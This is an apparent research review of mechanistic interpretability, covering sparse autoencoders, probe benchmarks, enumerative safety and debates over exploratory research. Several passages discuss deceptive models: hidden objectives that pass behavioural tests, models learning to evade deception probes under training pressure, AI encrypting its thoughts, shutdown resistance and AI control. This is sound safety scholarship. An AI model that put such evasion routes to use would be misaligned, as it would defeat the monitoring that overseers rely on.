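A related objection comes from an online discussion of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical ways to explain neural networks. The discussion began partly in response to a remark that mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal parts, had done very little to beat baselines at downstream tasks. One participant agreed but thought this was the wrong test, because most science would fail it. Darwin would get no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops, and relativity would look unproductive until the atomic bomb. The participant preferred to ask whether researchers had learned how networks work or made principled predictions that could have turned out false.

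Relativity and evolution do well by that standard. During the 1919 eclipse, astronomers checked Einstein's prediction about the bending of starlight. Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar tube about a foot long and predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Entomologists described one in 1903. Both predictions would count as proxy tasks under Google DeepMind's broad definition. The objection is stronger against Marks's demand that findings beat methods from outside interpretability, though Marks doesn't want everyone to work that way.

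The discussion also shows why people want some external check, since the objector and another participant agreed on most of the facts but not on how much understanding they amounted to. The objector thought there was strong evidence that networks store interesting features in superposition. The other participant replied that people would have guessed, without looking at any model, that neurons do more than one thing. The objector answered that sparse autoencoders, surprisingly, produce more understandable features than an older statistical method does. The other participant said that each of those features explains only a tiny fraction of what the model does.

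Potts is more confident than either of them, claiming that deep causal theories always produce transformative hypotheses, techniques and products. He compares AI researchers who see no need for theory to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind. He also lists fields once dismissed as irrelevant, such as theoretical physics before the atomic bomb and number theory before modern encryption. But "always" is too strong, and he lists only fields that later proved useful, so we can't use them to estimate how often dismissed fields do.

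Potts says interpretability has not come close to making AI safe, and that most safety gains have come from testing behavior, adjusting training and designing robust software. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem in the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix the problem. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the time when such tests begin to fail. He loves the field's creative chaos, but he also wants more researchers to analyze problems that matter and fewer to choose toy problems that suit their methods.

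### Studying one model closely

In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) motivate exploratory work by criticizing how researchers use benchmarks. Researchers compete on a benchmark until models saturate it, then replace it and keep little of what they learned. Knowledge of mechanisms can last longer. Induction heads, described in GPT-2, remain relevant to understanding GPT-4, while the benchmarks that GPT-2 saturated in 2019 do not.

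Biecek and colleagues recommend studying individual models in depth, as neuroscientists have studied individual patients. The best-known patient, H.M., could no longer form lasting new memories after brain surgery. The psychologist Brenda Milner studied him for over fifty years, and his case revealed the role of the hippocampus in memory. They also cite Alfonso Caramazza, who argued in 1986 that group studies average over patients with different injuries and can hide what a single patient would show. Similarly, the four datasets in Anscombe's quartet have nearly identical summary statistics but look very different when plotted.

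But Biecek and colleagues add that single cases generate hypotheses, and group studies have to test how general they are. For example, when Milner and the surgeon William Scoville published H.M.'s case in 1957, they reported tests of nine patients. They could connect the memory loss to the hippocampus because the loss appeared in those whose surgery had reached far enough back. Similarly, Google DeepMind investigated shutdown resistance closely in one model, and Palisade later tested others. The value of studying one model deeply is therefore a good argument against relying on leaderboards, but task-grounded researchers can do such studies too.

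### Is interpretability still pre-paradigmatic?

Olah and Jermyn's argument depends on the premise that interpretability has no established paradigm. A paradigm, a term from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, is roughly the shared concepts, methods and model solutions that guide a scientific community's work. Kuhn wrote that people gather facts more or less at random until their field has a paradigm, and then solve puzzles within it. When enough results fail to fit, the field enters a crisis that may end with a new paradigm.

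In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability already has a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and the older tradition of modeling the mind with artificial networks. He sees two waves of research within it. Researchers in the first wave looked for meaning in individual neurons, mainly in image classifiers, and found too many that responded to several unrelated things. Those in the second explained this by superposition and tried to undo the superposition with sparse autoencoders. He thinks the second wave has recently entered a crisis and that a third may be about to begin. He calls his post vague and handwavy, and says some of its claims depend on definitions a reasonable person could reject.

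Adam Shai replied that computational neuroscience is an unfortunate thing to inherit, since it has proved very hard to do on brains. He also asked what researchers should do differently if they have a poor paradigm instead of none. Others in the discussion would simply say that the field lacks good paradigms. A well-known 2017 experiment supports their concern. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running old video games. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong. A biologist might have called these "Donkey Kong transistors", which would have been a silly description of how the chip works. Ablation in neural networks uses the same logic, inferring what a component does from what fails when it is removed.

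For Olah and Jermyn's purposes, the label matters less than whether researchers agree on a short list of hypotheses about what a network's basic parts are. Researchers have no such agreement, and Kuhn described a crisis as the time when scientists start to consider a wider range of alternatives. Sharkey's account therefore supports exploration more than his title suggests.

By 2024 researchers had ideas definite enough to make predictions, which weakens the argument that the field is too young to be judged. Google DeepMind, for example, expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to hold up better on unfamiliar data. They mostly didn't, and finding this out didn't require a settled theory of features. The premise that researchers lack good hypotheses is plausible for how to divide a network into parts, but much less plausible for narrower questions such as how well probes generalize.

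### Does undirected research pay off?

The examples of Galileo, Newton and Darwin can't show how often undirected research succeeds. Several groups have tried to measure its contribution on a larger scale, and two early attempts reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight, which Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson described in *Science* in 1967. Teams of scientists and engineers compared 20 weapons systems with their predecessors and traced the improvements to 710 research "events". They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science.

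The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, sponsored TRACES, a study published in 1968. TRACES examined five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. It attributed about 70% of roughly 340 key events to research with no practical mission, 20% to mission-oriented research and 10% to development. The research with no practical mission peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

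The two studies' findings differ partly because the Hindsight teams looked back only about twenty years, while the TRACES researchers went back fifty or more. Sherwin and Isenson themselves accepted that undirected science had been immensely valuable over the longer period. The sponsors may also have influenced the findings, since each study favored the kind of research its sponsor paid for. Both studies began with successful products and worked backward, so neither could count research that led nowhere.

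Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat avoided that problem in 2017 by starting from research grants. They followed more than 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 10% led directly to a patent, but about 30% produced an article that a patent cited, so most of the influence on patents was indirect. The researchers found no systematic relationship between how basic or applied a grant was and whether patents cited its results. This is evidence against the view that basic research is mostly useless, but it doesn't show that basic research does better than applied research.

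In the same year, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles through citations. An article that a patent cites directly is one step away, an article cited by that article is two steps away, and so on. Among articles with at least one citation, 80% were connected to a patent through some chain of citations, and 61% of patents were connected to an article. The usual distance was two to four steps. Articles that patents cited directly also tended to be more influential within science, which suggests that practical relevance and scientific importance often go together. This correlation doesn't show that one causes the other, since inventors may notice famous papers more easily.

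Given these results, a researcher who abandons every line of work without an immediate application would probably miss a lot. But they are weak evidence about how interpretability researchers should work. A citation doesn't prove that the invention needed the article. Studies that count all events or grants equally also can't test Ngo's claim that a few breakthroughs matter far more than everything else. "Basic" in these studies describes a project's subject or motive, while the present dispute is also about how to check results. Biologists with basic grants still run controlled experiments and make predictions that can fail, so their success doesn't support exploration without validation.

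The delays make these averages hard to apply to a small field whose objects of study change every year. If the interval in TRACES held for interpretability, which the study does not show, the undirected work of 2020 would produce useful results in the 2040s. Bau could accept that delay, but the results would come too late if AGI arrives soon, which is the case the Google DeepMind team most wants to prepare for.

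## The case for reverse-engineering whole networks

Bau would study networks even if the results never made AI safer, but Gao has a practical purpose. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he defends the goal of complete reverse engineering, which Google DeepMind had publicly given up four days earlier. He prefers this goal to work that would be useful sooner because he thinks full understanding would make it easier to find out what a model is really doing and would be more likely to stay useful as models change.

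### Gao's debugger

Gao thinks that understanding a network's mechanisms would improve on experiments on its behavior in the way that a debugger improves on print statements. Print statements display a value or two each time a program runs, and these small clues can add up to a misleading picture. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect everything it is holding in memory. Gao says that people who switch to a debugger suddenly notice many wrong assumptions they had been making. He thinks understanding mechanisms would be especially useful when several explanations fit a network's behavior equally well, such as when a model may be scheming.

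The comparison is a little too favorable. A debugger works well partly because people wrote the program and gave its variables meaningful names. Researchers can already read every activation in a network, but they don't know what the numbers mean. The equivalent of print statements is also sometimes enough, as when Google DeepMind explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by rewording a prompt. But Gao's argument holds for cases that outside tests can't settle, and Marks, who favors tasks, also thinks interpretability has most to offer there.

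Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from today's models, so researchers should look for knowledge that carries over. He argues that a safety technique is more likely to keep working if developers know why it works, or that they may at least get a warning before it fails. He compares relying on a technique without knowing why it works to fixing broken software by changing settings that sound vaguely relevant until the problem goes away. Someone who does this doesn't know which later change will bring the problem back.

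The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small gives some support to the case for reverse-engineering whole networks. Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict which sentences the model would get wrong, but it didn't lead them to expect the backup heads, which take over when the main heads are disabled. Partial understanding can therefore mislead researchers about some failures even when it correctly predicts others.

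### Feedback from stricter metrics

Gao thinks open-ended exploration is disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs, but he also wants regular feedback from internal metrics. He finds two kinds promising.

Researchers can test an explanation of when a feature is active by using it alone to predict the feature's activations, then replacing the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. They can test an explanation of a circuit by causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. If performance drops, the explanation has left something out.

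According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics anyone can think of, so researchers use weaker metrics and gradually make them stricter. He sees this as evidence that the field has plenty of room to measure progress. But a result that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one, so few people want to write that paper, and he wants the field to give more credit for rigor. His own team has found much smaller circuits by training models with few connections. He thinks better metrics could lead to a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and that studying it would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

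Gao admits that he has no watertight definition of full understanding, but he points out that AI companies have made very rapid progress on their metrics even though AGI is also hard to define. This analogy supports Google DeepMind's position at least as much as Gao's, because many of those metrics are tasks, such as solving math problems or fixing software.

Gao writes that full understanding "might not even be possible" but that the benefits would justify a big bet. He doesn't promise proofs or guarantees.

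### When developers optimize against a signal

Gao claims that deep understanding is more robust than shallow methods. Others make stronger claims for ambitious interpretability. A commenter who supports Gao argues that deep understanding also has a higher ceiling, meaning it could remain useful under pressure that would make shallow methods fail. The strongest claim is that only full reverse engineering could provide a guarantee.

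The commenter observes that many practical safety methods amount to finding a signal of bad behavior and optimizing against it. Suppose developers train a model to lower the reading of a probe that detects deception. The model could become honest, or it could become deceptive in a way the probe doesn't detect. Both changes lower the reading, so the training rewards both. Developers can reduce the pressure toward undetected deception by using the probe only to choose among several training methods, which the commenter thinks is better than training against it directly, but this may only delay the problem.

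One commenter thinks that understanding a network might increase how much developers can get out of the same signal, because they could see what was going wrong and correct the cause. The commenter also thinks that a signal based on deep understanding may be harder to evade, even if developers optimize against it just as hard. Another commenter warned that, in the worst case, an AI might encrypt its thoughts and pass every test until it was too late. Someone who fully understood the network might still find the part that decrypts them, because the model needs that part to use its own thoughts.

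This argument is plausible, but nobody can test it directly until someone has a full explanation of a capable model. It also gives developers a reason to be careful about how they use interpretability, whether shallow or deep. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, and he imagines developers scanning a model, treating it and scanning it again, as a doctor might. If they kept adjusting the model until the scan looked clean, they would be optimizing against the scan.

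### Listing every feature

The hope for a guarantee is older than Gao's essay. In a 2022 paper on superposition, researchers at Anthropic wanted a way to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought the most promising path was to identify every feature in the network, which would let researchers make claims about all of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) call this idea, known as enumerative safety, "an ambitious dream" in which a complete list of features would explain the model's computations and so guarantee that it won't do dangerous things such as deceiving people. They hoped their autoencoders would be a step toward it.

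The Anthropic researchers expected a complete list of features to include some about deception. A model that represents the world has to represent its unpleasant parts too, and one with no representation of deception couldn't follow the plot of *Othello*. Researchers would have to show something subtler than the absence of deception features, for example that none of them takes part in the circuits that determine the model's responses to users. That requires a complete list with correct labels, and the ability to recognize every combination of features that could amount to deception, even when no single feature looks suspicious.

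Early sparse autoencoders were a long way from reverse-engineering a whole network. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of a small model, Pythia-70M, with their autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, so the reconstruction had lost a lot of information. The feature labels also had problems. GPT-4 wrote them, and another model used them to predict when each feature would be active. For the first five features in one layer, the correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

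The contents of a complete list are also unclear. Cunningham and colleagues could make their dictionaries more accurate by letting more entries be active at once, and they found no natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations. In a January 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, a team reported interpretable features in an eight-layer model but had no clear evidence that these were the "true features" or that it had found them all. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces the hope for a complete catalog to an assumption that the whole computation consists of interpretable features, each with its own explicit representation. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objects that the procedure for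 enumerating features is "very poorly specified".

Marks doubts that completeness is so valuable. He reasons that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful. This seems right for finding problems, since each new feature may reveal one, but it doesn't hold for ruling them out, because a list covering 99% of the features can't show that the dangerous ones aren't in the remaining 1%.

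During the debate over pragmatic interpretability, a forum commenter imagined ambitious work producing "actual guarantees about models", such as certainty that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs. The commenter thought this could transform the prospects for AI safety and didn't see how pragmatic work could do the same. This is close to claiming that only ambitious work could provide guarantees, but the commenter didn't argue that.

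### Can anyone understand a whole model?

In the most searching objection posted under Gao's essay, a commenter asks what ambitious interpretability would allow people to do. If the goal is for a person to answer any question about a model without relying on another system, the commenter thinks it is unattainable, because a capable model has absorbed much of the world's detail and no human can hold it all. Defenders might reply that a person only needs to answer one question at a time and can look up the relevant details. But a perfect answer would still require an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, and that argument involves the whole model.

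Defenders of reverse-engineering whole networks could settle for answers that fall short of proof but are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. One commenter used to be more optimistic about reaching that standard. But networks compensate for damage, and some attention heads suppress the answer that others promote, so it is hard to show that an answer is that reliable. The commenter also questions whether this aim is still ambitious, since pragmatic researchers want more reliable answers too.

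AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly argues that researchers want a highly detailed description of an enormous model that is also short enough for people to grasp, and that there may be no such description. Potts answers such pessimism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* by noting that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, and biologists aren't discouraged. This is a good reason to keep trying, but biologists have learned a great deal without coming close to a complete account of any animal, so their success doesn't suggest that a complete account of a network is attainable.

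A better reply is that nobody has to hold the whole explanation in their head. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976, a computer checked nearly 2,000 cases. Most mathematicians came to trust the result without going through the cases themselves. A proof about a network could also leave parts of it unexplained. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever a certain internal score is above zero, and researchers can divide that score into a part they understand, *g*, and a remainder, *r*:

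score(x) = g(x) + r(x), with |r(x)| ≤ ε for every input x

The model is then certain to refuse whenever *g(x)* is greater than ε, whatever structure *r* contains. The researchers only need a limit on how large *r* can get, but it must hold for every possible input, and an average error on test data doesn't provide such a limit. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay raised the related problem that researchers might find a good explanation for each small region of the data without ever finding one that covers all of it.

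Gao and Google DeepMind could want the same kind of imperfect assurance and still do different work. Gao would spend years making tiny models interpretable because the methods might eventually matter, while Google DeepMind would ask much sooner whether those methods help with a task. The objector is comfortable with this difference, likes most of the ambitious research agendas, and thinks many of them are more likely to apply to very different future systems. Their main complaint is that people promote a goal because it would be wonderful to achieve, even though it is probably impossible.

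### Nanda on reliability

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but in a 2025 post he explained why he had changed his mind. He wrote the post partly in response to Amodei's essay and at first framed it as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception. He changed the framing after rereading the essay and seeing that Amodei hadn't made so strong a claim.

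Nanda now rejects the argument that a deceptive AI can easily say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. He accepts that tests of behavior have deep flaws, but he thinks people who make this argument are holding those tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers have no ground truth to check them against. Models seem to contain some clean structure along with a long tail of messy special cases. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the clean part, but he can't be sure.

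Showing that something is absent from a model is especially hard. If researchers look for deception and don't find it, they may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99%. A capable model might also learn to organize its computation in ways that defeat the available tools. Nanda is more hopeful that interpretability could show that a model is misaligned.

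He therefore sees interpretability as one layer of defense among several. Probes that take little compute could monitor every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a more demanding check, such as another model that reads the chain of thought. Interpretability could also improve tests of behavior, for instance by making a model believe that it isn't in a test. Even a mediocre method is useful if it fails in different cases from the others. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous cases, and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of cases. This would meet the 99.9% threshold that Nanda tentatively suggests for high reliability. If they all miss the same cases, the failure rate remains 10%. A model that is trying to deceive its developers would look for cases that every layer misses, and Nanda doesn't expect any combination of current methods to be highly reliable against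 superintelligence.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda's written argument is more tentative. He says he is not that confident in a forecast about where research might lead, and he makes an exception for a future in which large numbers of AGIs do interpretability research, which he doesn't feel able to reason about. This exception matters because the commenter who argued for a higher ceiling also hopes AI will do much of the work.

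### Other routes to assurance

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives the clearest reason to think some kind of interpretability is necessary. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so a clean record can't establish that the objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioral tests sufficient for showing that a model has some ability or for measuring bias. For hidden objectives and deception, they call interpretability "necessary but not yet sufficient".

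But the evidence they want doesn't require full reverse engineering. They propose that outside evaluators use probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and activation patching (copying activations from one run into another to see what changes). They cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These results are impressive for a shallow method, but they don't show how well the probes would work on a model that had learned to evade them.

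Statistics can provide a guarantee without any look inside the model. Suppose testers draw *n* conversations at random from those a model will have, and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, so with 95% confidence

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A million conversations without a failure would put the failure rate below about three in a million. Other researchers have derived more elaborate bounds for language models, and *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes one that uses a simpler predictor built from sparse autoencoder features. But these bounds limit only the average error on a given kind of input, so a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises could pass a million tests that don't include one.

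In principle, researchers could test a model on every possible input without understanding how it works. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens, which is too many to test. Understanding the model could help by letting one proof cover a huge number of inputs at once, and researchers have produced such proofs for very small models.

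Some proposals for limiting what an AI can do don't require developers to know its goals. In AI control, developers assume that a model may be misaligned and use monitoring and restrictions to prevent serious harm. Nanda expects this to be much easier with early transformative systems than with superintelligence. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, in which a verifier checks the system's behavior against a mathematical model of the world and a precise definition of safety. This could yield a proof even if nobody understood the network, but the proof would be only as reliable as the world model, and nobody has an adequate model for most of what people want AI to do.

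"Only" is therefore too strong for guarantees in general. It is more defensible for the guarantee the forum commenter had in mind, that a model is honest and would stay honest in situations nobody has tested. Statistical bounds don't extend to those situations, and control is designed to work even if the model is dishonest. A complete explanation of the network could settle whether the model would stay honest, if anyone managed to produce one.

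## What the sparse autoencoder results showed about metrics and tasks

For a while, sparse autoencoders were the leading candidate for a method of finding all of a network's features. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and do more basic science on them. By March 2025 the team had made this research a low priority. Both sides of the dispute over tasks now cite the episode as evidence for their view.

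### How researchers compared dictionaries

In the original design, a sparse autoencoder computes how active each dictionary entry is from the model's activations *x*, using a direction *e* and an offset *c* that it learns for that entry:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

Training balances the reconstruction error against a penalty, originally the sum of the entries' strengths. Some later designs penalize the number of active entries instead, and others keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries.

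Researchers have no list of the concepts a language model really uses, so they can't check a dictionary against one. Instead, they measure what share of the variation in the activations the reconstruction misses, and how much worse the model predicts text when they replace its activations with the reconstruction. Both measures usually improve when more entries can be active, but a dictionary that uses hundreds of entries for every word is hard to read. In 2024, researchers therefore compared designs by their error at the same sparsity, meaning the same average number of active entries. They counted a new design as progress if it had less error at every level of sparsity.

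This comparison is sensible, but it can give a better score to a worse dictionary. Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with S and another for snakes. Both should be active on the word "snake". An autoencoder can represent the word with one active entry instead of two by adding the "begins with S" direction to its snake entry. The reconstruction is just as accurate and uses fewer entries, so the score improves. But the S entry is now active on every word that begins with S except "snake", so the label "begins with S" is wrong. Researchers call this feature absorption, and they can't detect it from the reconstruction error or the sparsity.

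Scores for how understandable entries are can mislead too. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who reported Google DeepMind's results in March 2025, imagine a dictionary in which almost every entry responds to one pair of words, while a few unreadable entries do all the reconstruction. The average entry would have an excellent label, but most of what the dictionary does would remain unexplained. They recommend weighting each entry's score by how often it is active.

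### The error that remains

Larger dictionaries have less error, but a significant amount remains. Google DeepMind doubts that this is all noise from superposition, because larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones left in the error. At least some of the remaining error is therefore real content that the dictionary has missed.

The team sees no sign that the error will go away and doesn't know how much error is tolerable, which is one reason it turned to a task. An optimist could still take the results as a reason to keep building larger dictionaries.

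### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues wanted a task that people outside interpretability care about and that might favor sparse autoencoders. They chose detecting harmful requests to a chat model, including those disguised by unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary probe can use every activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful dictionary entries to avoid learning such patterns and to work better on new kinds of prompts.

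The experiment used the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests with four kinds of jailbreak attached and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in a harmful passage. The 3,850 prompts in the unfamiliar test set came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and different kinds of harmless request.

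The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where the score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 entries they fit it and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

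Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the reconstructed activations, which shows how the remaining error affected probe performance. Compared with probes on the original activations, these scored 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the information lost in reconstruction mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

The task revealed a failure but not its cause. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would work poorly. The dictionary may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may represent accidental patterns just as clearly as meaningful ones. The team guesses that several of these explanations are true. Some would be reasons to build better autoencoders, while others would be evidence against the whole approach.

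The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders. While inspecting dictionary entries, the team noticed that one of the best at separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions. The team corrected this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, and these corrections presumably helped the ordinary probe too.

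### More datasets and stronger baselines

One task could be a bad match for the method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. Some questions were easy to state, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, and others were subtler, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activity differed most between the two answers, then trained a probe on those entries.

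They compared the autoencoder probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. They wanted to know whether a researcher who already had those five methods would gain anything from a sparse autoencoder. For each dataset, they picked the best of the five using validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, so that no method got credit for a lucky test score. Then they added the autoencoder probes to the options and repeated the process.

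With plenty of balanced data, the process picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this, so they made the problems harder. They used as few as two training examples, made one answer rare, or mislabeled up to half the examples. They also tested probes on data that differed from the training data, such as sentences in another language. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

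One dictionary entry, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the entry wasn't active on the French phrase at all. An accurate label would have specified English, but someone reading only English examples would have had no reason to add that.

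Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. The Anthropic team had used each entry's highest activity anywhere in the text, not just at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built an ordinary probe that could also combine information from the whole text, and the share fell to 8.7%.

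The two lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, describe this as a recurring pattern in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They write that they had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines, but promising results kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Their experience supports the critics' insistence on baselines. It also means that testing on a task isn't enough to prevent false positives, because a weak baseline would have produced one.

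The most direct evidence about internal metrics comes from their comparison of eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs generally had lower error at a given sparsity, but probes built on them improved only slightly, and the trend was not statistically significant. With eight designs and noisy scores, the comparison could have missed a modest real improvement.

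### Steering and a partial rebuttal

Steering is a more natural use for a dictionary of concepts, and one its supporters had advertised. In 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had turned up one feature. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) tests whether a method can make a model's responses include a given concept and whether it can detect that concept in text. On Gemma 2 models, sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered better than any method that changed the activations. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activations for text without the concept from the average for text with it.

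In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal, arguing that the benchmark underestimated the autoencoders. When they use labeled examples to choose and name dictionary entries, steering with those entries comes close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that the benchmark uses as a reference. This suggests that some of the poor performance in *AxBench* came from picking the wrong entries or trusting bad labels, and that the dictionaries contained more useful directions than the original scores indicated.

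The rebuttal relies on labeled examples, but one attraction of a sparse autoencoder is that it finds concepts without them. Someone who has labeled examples can also fine-tune the model or compute a steering vector directly, so matching LoRA doesn't yet give them a reason to train a sparse autoencoder.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found that high sparsity may not be crucial for successful steering. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that dictionaries with more active entries produced better probes. Researchers had treated sparsity as half of the standard for judging a dictionary, but more sparsity didn't seem to help with steering or probing.

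### Where the dictionaries helped

Google DeepMind also cites a more favorable study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders seemed better than the alternatives for building classifiers that detect personal information. But an alternative did better on English data alone. The autoencoders' advantage therefore presumably came from other languages, which suggests that results in one language don't reliably predict results in another.

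The dictionaries have been more useful for finding things nobody was looking for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, supervised by members of the Google DeepMind team, were studying why models make up facts when they came across entries that seemed to track whether a model had any information about a person or thing. Changing the activity of these entries could make the model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or refuse a simple question it could have answered. The DeepMind team finds this convincing partly because the researchers did not use refusal to search for the entries. The team also credits sparse autoencoders with helping researchers extract a hidden goal in an auditing game.

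Sparse autoencoders can also uncover problems in data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They checked these conflicts and found that many of the sentences labeled grammatical were not. A panel of three language models later rejected about 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. In another dataset, a punctuation feature separated human writing from AI writing because the AI text more often ended in a period.

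Ordinary probes also revealed both problems once the researchers knew to check. Kantamneni and Engels still think the autoencoders made the work considerably easier. They also suspect their baseline would miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important. A benchmark that gave people a few hours to find what was wrong with a dataset might therefore favor autoencoders. These successes support using exploratory research to generate hypotheses that someone then tests in another way.

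### Explanations of random networks

In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The autoencoders found entries that seemed interpretable, even though the transformers had learned nothing. This result casts doubt on exploratory findings more directly than a lost comparison does.

A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so the activations for "keys" still differ from those for "drink". An entry that is active on "keys" can have a good label even if it indicates only that the word was in the text. Olah and Jermyn raised the same worry about saliency maps.

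In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard methods, they found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that their field has many findings of this kind. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state which alternatives it must outperform, and report how uncertain it is.

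Their simplest proposal is to run the same method on copies of the network with random weights. If *B* is the number of random copies and *b* is how many of them score at least as well as the trained network, the estimated p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a finding passes the usual 5% threshold only if the trained network beats every copy.

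Méloux and colleagues applied this test to BERT, an older language model, using probes that predict whether a film review is positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, which would normally look like evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. But the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did pass, but only at the middle layers.

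They think the deeper cause of false discoveries is that the data often fit several incompatible explanations. If a network has two parallel paths that can each produce an answer, a circuit containing either path will pass a faithfulness test. More data of the same kind won't single out one circuit as the explanation, so researchers have to ask a narrower question or accept a range of explanations.

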